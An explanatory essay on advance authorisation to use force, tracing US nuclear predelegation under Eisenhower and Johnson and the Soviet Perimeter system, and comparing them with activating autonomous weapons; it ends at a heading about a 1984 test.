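# Advance authority to use force, from Cold War nuclear predelegation to autonomous weapons

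## What it means to authorise force in advance

Predelegation means giving someone permission in advance to use a weapon under stated conditions, without further approval. The term comes from Cold War nuclear planning. President Dwight Eisenhower gave such permission to a few senior American commanders in the late 1950s, and the Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system for passing launch authority to a bunker crew if contact with the country's leaders was lost. Militaries now face a similar choice with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after a person activates them.

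Governments authorised force in advance long before nuclear weapons existed. Feaver and Geers note in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, their comparison of nuclear and cyber command, that for centuries governments sent naval commanders to sea with orders about what to do while nobody could reach them. Nuclear weapons made mistakes more destructive, which made two questions pressing. The first is whether an advance grant adds to the number of decision points, meaning people, crews or machines able to start using force without anyone else's approval. The second is whether it leaves less time to stop an error.

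Permission to fire is separate from the physical ability to do so. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, argues that every nuclear state gives its forces that ability at some point, whatever it has decided about authority, and that states differ mainly in when they do it. A crew with an unlocked missile may lack permission to fire it, and a commander with permission may lack the unlocking code. Advance permission is therefore useful only to someone who also has the ability to fire.

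### The six parts of a grant

Whoever writes an advance grant has to settle six things, or leave them dangerously unsettled.

1. The holder is the person, crew or machine that receives the permission. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read his instructions, according to Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.
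2. The trigger is the condition that makes the grant usable. It may be an attack, a declared crisis or loss of contact with the authority that would otherwise decide.
3. The permitted targets and weapons set how far the holder may go. A February 1957 draft of the American authorisation, which Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, summarises, ruled out a nuclear response to minor attacks and required commanders to use no more than the task needed.
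4. The checks are whatever the holder must do first, such as trying every available channel to the president.
5. The right to pass the authority on may be wide, narrow or absent. Eisenhower did not want it to reach the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, for instance, without his specific approval, as documents published by the National Security Archive show.
6. Expiry is the date or event that ends the grant. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of the Strategic Air Command and its nuclear bombers and missiles, the authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor. Revocation, the withdrawal of a grant before anyone has used it, is a separate act, and it requires a way of telling the holder.

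The conditions on advance authority are hard to write because someone drafting them in peacetime has to imagine a war that, in Feaver and Geers's account, planners can only dimly foresee. Tight conditions may leave whoever holds the authority unable to act in an unforeseen situation, while loose ones hand over judgement that political leaders meant to keep. Feaver and Geers see a need for some flexibility but consider wide latitude undesirable with nuclear weapons, and they offer no formula for how much to allow.

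A recent non-nuclear case suggests how advance authority can go wrong. On 1 March 2026, during the American and Israeli bombardment of Iran, Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, and one struck foreign workers' housing and injured a person. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the attacks "not our choice". He explained, in remarks also carried by RFE/RL, that military units had become isolated and were acting on general instructions given to them in advance. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had prepared for this since about 2009, with a separate headquarters and chain of command in each of the country's 31 provinces. If Araghchi's account is true, authority passed to the intended units under the intended conditions, and the fault was perhaps in the target list or in the lack of any way to call the units back. The account may be false, because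 Oman's foreign minister had been meeting American envoys ahead of indirect talks between Washington and Tehran, which gave Iran good reason to disown the strike, and advance authority makes such a denial easier to offer and harder to check.

### What predelegation is not

An advance grant of authority lends one presidential power to an officer, on conditions, while the president keeps the office. Succession, under the Constitution and the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, passes all the powers of the office to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, and so on down a list. American policy treats any nuclear use that does not trace back to the president as unauthorised. For that reason, *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, describes predelegation as preserving presidential control "as a legal construct" while giving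 the military more freedom in practice.

The boundary is less clear when the president is alive but out of contact. Feaver and Geers discuss devolution, a scheme in which military command would pass to the secretary of defense and then to the highest-ranking officers as each person above dropped out. Suppose the link to the secretary comes back for ten minutes and fails again. Two people may then each believe they are in command, which Feaver and Geers call the problem of "multiple presidents". A grant of authority that lapses once contact is restored gives a clearer rule, although they concede that handing authority back during a fast-moving crisis would be difficult.

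Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs defined "launch under attack" in the same way. The president still gives the order, but may have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide, according to some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service. In 1968, planners at the Strategic Air Command concluded that "fire on warning" was the best military answer to one kind of Soviet missile threat but was politically unacceptable. The National Security Archive (2019) suggests that the likely objection was the loss of presidential control.

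Even so, the same launch can be both prompt and decided by a commander in the president's place. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of rapid launch, pointed out that commanders with advance authority had to wait for confirmation of an attack but would not have waited for evidence of massive destruction. The Strategic Air Command called a launch at that point "launch under attack" too.

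Self-defence does not require a special grant of advance authority. American troops in Afghanistan could return fire, and even chase attackers beyond their base, under standing rules that covered any unit in that position. The attack itself creates the right to use force, which extends about as far as stopping the attacker. Advance authority can go much further and allow retaliation against an enemy who poses no immediate danger to the holder.

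Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* describes a National Security Council meeting in February 1956 at which Eisenhower asked the council to picture a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack. He suggested that the commander would use every weapon at hand. The example made a nuclear air-defence missile sound like a soldier's rifle fired in self-defence. But the draft instructions of 1958 allowed commanders to strike all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet-bloc territory. James Lay, the council's executive secretary, accepted in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that this fitted the definition of defence, but warned that with long-range weapons it might become equivalent to retaliation.

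When an order is given, someone in authority has already decided that force will be used, whereas a grant of authority lets its holder judge whether the occasion has come. The directive that General Carl Spaatz received in July 1945 has elements of both. It ordered his bombers to drop the first atomic bomb on one of four listed Japanese cities as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed, which left some latitude about the day and the place. It also told them to drop additional bombs as soon as the project staff had made them ready, with no number or end date, which looks much more like a standing permission. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped on Japan without his express authority.

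### Always and never

Explanations of why a leader would give up control of such a decision usually start from what Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the always/never dilemma. Feaver (2017) explained it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*. A nuclear force deters only if it will always work when properly ordered, even after a devastating attack. It must also never go off by accident or without authority, since a single detonation could set off a wider war. Engineers and commanders can serve both aims up to a point, but beyond it the aims conflict. A coded lock on a warhead stops a thief, but it also stops a loyal officer who has lost touch with the people holding the code. Giving launch authority to lower-ranking officers has the reverse effect. It may defeat an enemy's plan for a disabling first strike, but it raises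 the chance that a confused officer fires during a battle.

Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones, and so call the problem a trilemma.

In the 1950s the United States had no efficient way to get a nuclear order from the president to the forces and, in Knight-Boyle's judgement, effectively no early warning. An enemy might hope to prevent the whole arsenal from being used by destroying Washington, or cutting its links to the bomber bases, with a few weapons. Feaver argued to the senators that this hope is dangerous because it rewards whoever strikes first and early in a crisis. Advance permission removes that reward, provided the enemy suspects it exists. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, two State Department officials, Smith and Bowie (1957), advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in May 1957 to accept plans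 for giving the head of the Strategic Air Command such authority in case a nuclear attack prevented communication with the president.

The alternative to predelegation was to build a network that would survive anything. Feaver and Geers think this would have been prohibitively expensive even if engineers could have done it, and they call predelegation "essentially free" by comparison. That seems too generous on their own argument. A grant meant to work after Washington is gone cannot depend on a code kept there. The holder needs everything required to issue a valid launch order, and can therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. So predelegation requires safeguards against misuse, and even with them the government relies heavily on the holder's integrity and good sense.

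### Complexity and coupling

A trustworthy holder can still be wrong, and errors are easier to recover from in some systems than in others. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified technological systems and organisations by their interactive complexity and coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which the parts of a system can affect one another in ways its operators did not foresee. Coupling is how quickly and directly an event in one part forces events in another. When coupling is tight, people have little time or slack to notice a fault and step in.

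Perrow's leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down within seconds. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Cooling water drained away for more than two hours. Another instrument seemed to show that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

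None of these faults was very unusual on its own. The system was complex because a valve, a lamp and a water gauge could combine to give trained people a false picture, and it was tightly coupled because heat kept building in the core while they tried to work out what was happening. A university is also complex in Perrow's sense, since its departments affect each other in unplanned ways, but it is loosely coupled because a mistake on Friday can usually wait until Monday. Perrow claimed that where high complexity and tight coupling occur together, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, however careful the staff.

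An advance grant of authority adds another decision-maker, who may have incomplete information, and removes the pause in which that person would have called headquarters. Feaver and Geers compare the possible result to the interlocking mobilisations that preceded the First World War.

### Switching on an autonomous weapon

Sometimes even the officer on the spot is too slow. In cyber defence, the damage is often complete before a commander has collected any evidence, and Feaver and Geers conclude that the real counterpart of nuclear predelegation there may be authority for a machine to respond automatically.

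An autonomous weapon, in the US Defense Department's 2023 wording, is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. An officer who switches a ship's missile defences to automatic, for example, decides that they should shoot down anything that approaches fast enough, from certain directions, during certain hours. The officer makes this decision for a whole class of future events, without seeing the particular object that the weapon will fire at, and may learn of that object only afterwards. A president who signs an advance grant is in much the same position, having approved a response to attacks of a certain kind without knowing which attack, if any, will come.

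In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders do their careful thinking beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive", because machines may act faster than people can follow, or so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention. The idea is modelled on the medical directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. Commanders would prepare by working with the system in trials, and in simulations slowed down or speeded up to a human pace, until they knew how it behaved. They would remain answerable for what it did.

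The medical comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a clinician reads the patient's directive at the bedside and can see when the case is not the one the patient had in mind. Eisenhower relied on similar judgment when he asked that his commanders be of one mind about the "letter and the spirit" of their instructions. An autonomous weapon has only the letter of its instructions, in the form of its programming and the limits set at activation. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross objects on related grounds, because users have difficulty anticipating and limiting what such weapons will do. It wants effective human supervision with the means to intervene and switch the weapon off in time, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

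## What Eisenhower and Johnson allowed commanders to do

Eisenhower's officials argued for more than three years over the wording of the instructions before he asked his commanders to agree on their spirit. The officials started with a narrow permission to shoot down bombers and later extended it to retaliation against the Soviet Union. President Lyndon Johnson reissued the instructions in March 1964 and cut them back in October 1968. The released papers show fairly well who could do what, though with some large gaps.

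### Shooting down bombers

The National Security Council's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (March 1956) left the president to decide whether to authorise nuclear use in advance. A month later, Eisenhower gave that authorisation for weapons meant to explode over or near the United States.

The argument for this came from a panel of outside experts under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which reported in February 1955. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament of American air defence. Bombers flew too high and too fast for existing weapons to hit reliably, but a nuclear blast would destroy them even with a near miss. The panel wanted defenders to attack bombers as far from their targets as possible,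 which meant firing as soon as the warning system had identified them. That left too little time to find the president and get his permission, so the panel asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

The panel also argued that the weapons would do little harm on the ground. The warheads were small and would go off high up, and firing every one of them would release about as much energy as a single strategic bomb. Much of the case for giving up control rests on this claim, but it covers only physical damage. If an officer mistook an airliner for a bomber, the explosion could have convinced other commanders that a nuclear war had begun. The historian Christopher Bright suggests that air-defence weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because they were so widespread and officers could fire them without asking permission. In 1961 they made up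 as much as a fifth of the arsenal. During the Cuban missile crisis the following year, senior defence officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons, but did not realise that the plans relied entirely on nuclear ones.

Eisenhower approved the air-defence authorisation on 18 April 1956, according to Lay, or on 19 April, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. It covered air attacks on the United States and its territories, and the coastal zones where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves. Lay listed a third area, which censors have deleted. The Air Force did not declare the Genie, a nuclear rocket for its interceptors, operational until more than eight months later, on 1 January 1957.

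Eisenhower's officials meant to keep the authorisation secret, but General Earle Partridge, the head of Continental Air Defense Command, disclosed it in September 1957. *U.S. News & World Report* asked him whether he needed the president's permission to use an atomic rocket. He said yes, but that the president had already approved using any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". He added that he would probably be on the phone to people when the weapon went off.

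The interview drew little reaction until October 1958, when Jack Raymond of *The New York Times* caused a stir by citing it. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, asked for an explanation. The Pentagon had cleared the interview but had later sent out a broadly worded message withdrawing permission to discuss the subject. Partridge had disregarded the message because he could not tell whether it applied to his command. Quarles sympathised, and told Eisenhower that the Pentagon was sending out a more precise message.

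Only press relations were at stake, and the leak may have helped, because advance authority deters a strike on Washington only if the enemy suspects it exists. But an officer with nuclear authority had interpreted an ambiguous order in the way that gave him more freedom. The people drafting the wider instructions had to expect other officers to do the same when far more was at stake.

### The authorisation of May 1957

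On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. According to Lay, it kept the permission for air defence and added three more. Commanders could use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States from the sea, and against forces of the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" (the Soviet Union, China and their allies) that attacked American forces abroad or in international waters. They could also retaliate for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The authorisation would take effect only after the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them.

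The February 1957 draft that Wellerstein summarises let a commander act if he was unable to get a decision from the president, or if he judged that time and circumstances did not permit one. Investigators can check afterwards whether a telephone line was dead, but the second condition was more a matter of opinion, and it was left to a commander whose forces were under attack. The final instructions kept a version of this condition, in the phrase that Feaver and Geers later used in their title, but narrowed it slightly by requiring that the urgency "clearly" rule out a presidential decision.

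The State and Defense departments then disagreed about allies. At a meeting with Eisenhower on 27 June 1958, State officials said that keeping the decision in the president's hands was a great political advantage, but Dulles did not press the point. According to Burr, Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their soil or even expel American forces. Eisenhower ruled that commanders must not break agreements with host countries, and he told the State Department to try to revise any agreement that stopped American forces from defending themselves.

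Lay noticed that the new draft had changed one paragraph. The original required "the consent of the country" whose territory was involved, but the new draft made the authority subject to "applicable agreements or understandings, if any", so no consent was required where no agreement existed. This change could matter in practice because the limits on the United States varied by country. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a State Department paper from the Berlin crisis of 1961 that listed them. The United States needed the prime minister's agreement to use British bases, but faced "no limitations" in West Germany and South Korea.

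### Lay's hard cases

On 3 September 1958 Lay sent his analysis of the latest draft to Gordon Gray, the president's special assistant for national security. The draft defined an attack as "a major hostile assault" whose scale and target put U.S. security or a major U.S. force in immediate and grave danger.

The 1957 authorisation allowed the authority to be passed no further down than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets (such as the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean) and air forces. The 1958 draft added joint task forces and other commands "equivalent in stature". Lay did not think this changed the original sense, but someone would now have to judge whether a command was equivalent, rather than just check it against a list.

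He was more troubled by the examples, one of which counted a submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater as an attack. Lay supposed that the drafters saw a single attempt as enough evidence of hostile intent to fit the definition. But the definition depends on the scale of the assault, and one submarine is a major assault only if it is carrying something like a nuclear weapon. It might be spying, or lost. An officer with minutes to decide would probably look for the example that matched what he saw rather than work back through the definition, so the example lowers the threshold in practice. A nuclear response would also be odd, because the explosion could be in or beside an American port. Burr's list of the attack scenarios in the final instructions includes a submarine launching missiles at the United States and does not mention harbours. The harbour example may still have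 survived, though, because so much of the text is deleted.

Another provision let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Sino-Soviet Bloc. Lay asked about the Middle East, where Marines had been ashore in Lebanon since July and a local air force or navy might attack American forces. Under the draft, a commander who could not tell whose aircraft were bombing him could treat them as Soviet and reply with nuclear weapons, provided the attack was big enough. The best argument for this rule is that a commander might lose his fleet while trying to identify his attackers, but the rule puts the whole risk of a mistake on whoever is wrongly blamed. The rule for retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States was stricter, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed it only against "the enemy identified as responsible".

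Lay warned that strikes inside Soviet-bloc territory could go beyond defence and become retaliation, the only one of his concerns that later versions visibly addressed. He also asked whether a phrase about places "within effective enemy striking range" of the United States meant anything now that ballistic missiles could cross oceans.

By December, Gray was telling Eisenhower that the earlier language had been too broad. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Quarles explained that commanders could now pursue attackers into any territory necessary except the Soviet Union, and could go there too once the United States had been attacked. This answered part of Lay's objection, but commanders could still attack airfields in Poland or China, and Soviet territory would lose its protection when commanders were most likely to be confused.

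### Eisenhower's objections

At that meeting, on 19 December 1958, Eisenhower raised hard cases of his own. He asked whether, if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also recalled the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major battle. If China attacked, he thought American forces might hit the bases that threatened them but would not go so far as "to hit Chungking with big weapons".

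He also asked whether the instructions applied only when the enemy had used nuclear weapons. Gray said that they covered any attack that threatened to destroy American forces overseas, nuclear or not, as long as the situation was clear. So a commander might be the first in a war to use a nuclear weapon. Burr reports that Eisenhower had reservations about this but found it consistent with his idea of deterrence, and NATO was in any case planning to use nuclear weapons early in a big European war.

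Quarles answered most of the president's examples the same way. He said that the letter in front of them set out principles, and that each commander would receive separate instructions, approved by the president, that dealt with such contingencies. Eisenhower dropped the subject, although he had just said that the possible conditions were infinitely various, and writing separate letters to six or seven commanders would not reduce their number. Officials have released only fragments of those letters, too little to show whether any mentioned a torpedoed carrier.

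Eisenhower kept the letter to study, approved a version in January 1959 and went on revising it until May 1960. In June 1958 he had said that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles, that the language must not give commanders "license" to use nuclear weapons. He also wanted to approve the wording of any supplementary guidance himself.

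Eisenhower paid attention to wording and could remove a phrase that invited misuse, but he could not specify in advance how a reasonable officer would respond to two torpedoes. For that he relied on knowing the officers. Burr says he had great confidence that they would not overstep their instructions.

### The instructions of 1959–60

The final instructions are clear about two of the six parts of a grant, the holder and the trigger, but much less clear about the other four, mostly because of deletions.

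Those with advance authority included the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of the American commands in Europe and the Atlantic. According to the National Security Archive (2001), they also included the secretary of defense, who could order retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States if he could not reach the president or a successor. Their powers differed. The released text for the Strategic Air Command covers attacks on the United States from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation. The list in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* omits attacks on the United States from the sea, which makes sense for a commander based in France.

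The drafters tried hard to keep small incidents from triggering the authority. Commanders could respond only to an attack on "major" American forces that showed an "evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". The scenarios included bombing or strafing of a major force and a large assault on an area it occupied. This wording would have excluded the attack on the *Panay*. It would probably have excluded the two torpedoes as well, though a commander whose carrier group lost its carrier could reasonably conclude that the attacker intended to make the group militarily ineffective.

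The instructions limited targets and weapons mainly through general warnings, such as a rule confining nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity". More specific limits followed, but censors have redacted nearly all of them.

The checks were strictest for retaliation. The Joint Chiefs assumed that after a nuclear attack the president would know roughly as much as the Defense Department about its size and origin. Retaliation therefore had to wait for his order, unless immediate communication between him and the department's responsible officials was impossible. Someone also had to confirm the attack using procedures the president had approved. Commanders had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation", and the Atlantic commander had a set procedure for confirming that he had lost contact.

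The 1957 text set the lowest level to which the authority could be passed down, but Eisenhower insisted on approving particular cases himself, so an eligible commander did not automatically have it. A commander's use of the authority ended when contact was restored. No released passage sets an end date for the standing permission, which carried over to the next president.

### Bundy's warning and Johnson's version

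On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower had his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, show Kennedy the book of advance authorisations. Goodpaster wrote in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961) that he had explained their great value in making sure the country "could not be caught by surprise".

But eleven days later McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in a memo that a subordinate commander who faced substantial Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Robert Dallek quotes the memo in *JFK vs. the Military* (2013).

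Bundy's warning of a holocaust was fair, but it left out that the outcome would depend on how the Soviet Union responded. A commander in Europe who could not reach the president could answer a conventional assault with nuclear weapons, but he could not strike the Soviet Union unless the United States was also under attack. The National Security Archive notes that Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war, and that nobody yet knows whether they meant it. Kennedy left the arrangements in place because, according to Burr, he did not want to go against a major military decision by Eisenhower, the commander of D-Day.

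Johnson received a briefing on updated instructions from the Joint Chiefs on 4 March 1964. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) quotes a military aide's notes on who would decide if commanders were "unable to get President". The decision would pass to the vice president and then to the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara. The United States had no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line. Johnson and the generals apparently meant to go straight to McNamara, which would have made it harder to tell who held the president's powers and who was acting on authority he had delegated.

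Johnson approved the instructions on 26 March, on the understanding that they were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. That autumn his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, talked about commanders' advance authority during the election campaign, and Johnson denied that they had any. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), which Bundy sent him on 23 September, remains the clearest account of the whole scheme.

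Bundy described four emergencies:

| Emergency | What the commander could attack | Duty to contact the president |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
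| Nuclear attack on the United States that calls for retaliation | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack | Every effort |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" |

Bundy traced the difference to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was "a very much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces. It was reasonable to set stricter conditions for a strategic attack on the Soviet Union, which would kill millions, than for destroying a bomber in the upper atmosphere, which would kill its crew. The Killian panel had reasoned similarly.

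The weakness was the word "imminent", because it required a commander to judge what the other side was about to do. He could see bombers crossing the coast, but he had to guess whether a submarine's captain intended to fire. If he guessed wrong, he would have used the first nuclear weapon in a war that the Soviet Union had not begun. The Soviet Union would then have had to decide how to respond, even if the target was small and far from any city.

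The exception for a commander trying to preserve his command also deserves some suspicion. It applied to American forces abroad, including any in a fight over Berlin, which American presidents considered one of the most likely routes to war with the Soviet Union. A general whose divisions were collapsing could reasonably say that he had no time to keep calling Washington. Bundy did not extend the exception to a commander retaliating for an attack on the United States, perhaps because any surviving bombers and missiles could still strike after another hour of calling.

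### What Johnson changed in 1968

By 1968 the instructions had the code name Furtherance. Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, recommended three changes to them at a White House meeting on 14 October, between discussions of Vietnam (National Security Archive, *Notes of the Meeting*, 1968).

1. The old orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack. Under the new ones the response could go to either country, and it could be limited if the attack was accidental, for example.
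2. The response to a conventional attack would be conventional. The existing plan called for a nuclear one.
3. Commanders would receive two documents where they had previously had one. Burr explains that the extra document summarised American nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, called the revision essential and said the existing arrangement "was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the revision the next day.

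Many millions of people could have died under the old rule on China. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs had estimated that a full American attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. While the plan for that attack was being written, General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had protested that it was unfair to attack China if the Chinese had done nothing. The next version of the plan allowed the president to spare any country on the target list. Burr thinks that the 1964 Furtherance instructions gave commanders no explicit direction to do so. If he is right, an officer acting in a dead president's place would have had cruder choices than the president, with less information and probably less time.

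Clifford's account is hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary of four years earlier. Bundy described retaliation as an attack on the Soviet Union and did not mention China. He also wrote that the response to an assault on American forces abroad must not strike the Soviet Union itself. Burr reads the 1968 notes to mean that even a conventional or accidental attack would have brought the full response against both the Soviet Union and China. The notes support this reading fairly well for accidental attacks but less well for conventional ones, since Clifford said only that the plan called for a nuclear response, which might have been the restricted kind Bundy described. Bundy may have simplified for a busy president, or Clifford may have been describing a war plan underlying the instructions. Burr is unsure which plan Clifford meant.

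According to the notes, Clifford also said that the old instructions "ordered" a full response. If he chose the word carefully, the instructions were closer to a standing order than to a permission, and the officer who received them would have had little to decide except whether the attack was real.

Burr sees the switch to a conventional reply as an implicit policy of not using nuclear weapons first. He connects it with McNamara's advice to two presidents and with NATO's decision in 1967 to move away from an automatic nuclear response. Air defence was probably an exception. When the Pentagon sent out the new instructions in November, it reminded commanders of the air-defence authority they had held since 1956. As far as the released summaries show, that authority did not require them to wait for an incoming bomber to use a nuclear weapon first.

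Johnson narrowed what a commander could do, but his officials also set out in the new instructions how "personal authority" would pass to someone else if the head of air defence, the Strategic Air Command, the Pacific Command or the European Command was unavailable.

### How the arrangement ended

The evidence is poor after Richard Nixon inherited the Furtherance instructions in January 1969. Johnson's staff apparently passed the papers to Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, but Burr found nothing to show whether he and Nixon changed them. The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977) reported that Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst who had studied nuclear command in the Pacific, said he had heard Nixon had renewed the authority with modifications. That is hearsay, but Ellsberg had been right about Eisenhower's grants long before the government admitted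 to them. The air-defence authority, at least, must have become pointless by 1986, when the United States retired its last nuclear anti-aircraft weapons.

Later writers disagree about whether advance authority continued. Bruce Blair presumed in 1993 that it did. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether the practice survived in some form, or whether plans to keep the president's legal successors alive had replaced it. The Federation of American Scientists stated in 2025 that the last formal grant had lapsed in 1992.

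These positions conflict less than they seem to. Burr was describing what outsiders could establish, and a grant might well have lapsed unannounced in 1992. Blair knew the launch system from the inside, but his presumption a year later is weak evidence that no secret change had occurred. The Federation's date is the most specific claim and probably the best guide to the formal grants, though it does not rule out a less formal or later arrangement.

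There is weak evidence to the contrary. When a government panel released the 1959–60 instructions in 2001, the Defense Department's representative apparently objected to full disclosure because some of the text related to war plans still in effect. But those passages may have dealt with targets or procedures rather than who could give the order.

Parts of those instructions remained secret after the release, including pages of the letters to individual commanders. When Burr wrote in 2012, the 1964 instructions were available only in a heavily censored copy, and an observation McNamara made when he recommended them was missing. The 1968 instructions were still largely classified in 2020. In one cable from October 1968, reviewers blanked out a paragraph about the president's control of the nuclear war plan, although the government had released that paragraph in the 1990s.

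## How the Soviet Perimeter system passed on launch authority

The American predelegation instructions survive as documents, though censors have redacted much of them. Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from interviews that Soviet officers and engineers gave after the Cold War. Their accounts conflict on whether a person or a set of sensors would have made the final decision to launch.

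### The gap it filled

By the late 1970s Soviet leaders had begun to fear "decapitation", a nuclear strike that would kill them before they could order a reply. David Hoffman, a former Moscow bureau chief of *The Washington Post* and author of *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that the United States encouraged this fear. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a secret directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet leadership a target, and Pentagon officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. In December 1983 the United States installed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that Soviet planners assumed they would have 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack on radar and being hit. Hoffman puts the flight time to Moscow at perhaps six to ten minutes.

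In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, explains that the normal launch procedure required two separate decisions. In peacetime the missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably have held a conference call. They could then have sent a "preliminary command", which made a launch possible but did not fire any missiles. They would then have waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before deciding whether to order a launch. If an enemy had killed them while they waited, the missiles would have been ready to fire but nobody would have been left to give the order.

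### From the preliminary command to the missiles

Perimeter was meant to get the order out anyway. Accounts differ in detail, but the sequence was roughly this:

1. The leaders switch the system on in a crisis. In Podvig's account, the preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions are met. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. It contains part of the codes that normally stop lower units from launching.
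2. Sensors monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, air pressure and ground shock of nuclear explosions.
3. If they register an attack, the equipment tests the bunker's links to the General Staff. If a link still works, and between 15 minutes and an hour passes with no more signs of attack, the system shuts down, according to Thompson, because someone senior is presumably alive to give the order.
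4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the crew on duty in the bunker, over the heads of everyone who would normally stand between them and the leaders.
5. The bunker transmits a launch order through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, in hardened silos or on mobile launchers.
6. The rockets fly for about half an hour over the missile fields, broadcasting launch codes to whatever missiles have survived.

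In Blair's version, the General Staff's message gave the bunker crew both permission to fire and some of the means of doing so. The crew had neither before the message arrived, so an unstable officer in the bunker could do little harm in peacetime. This is an advantage over a standing grant, whose holder needs working codes at all times.

Modern missiles would have launched without help from the officers who looked after them. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, counts almost 6,000 officers on duty at the rocket forces' posts. An order sent through Perimeter could bypass them, so it could take effect even if the local crews were dead or refused to obey. The United States also had rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but missile crews normally had to record the order by voice for the rocket to transmit, as Blair (2014) explains in *Mad Fiction*. Thompson reports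 that the Americans never combined such rockets with explosion sensors in a single system because they feared an accident.

### The test of November 1984

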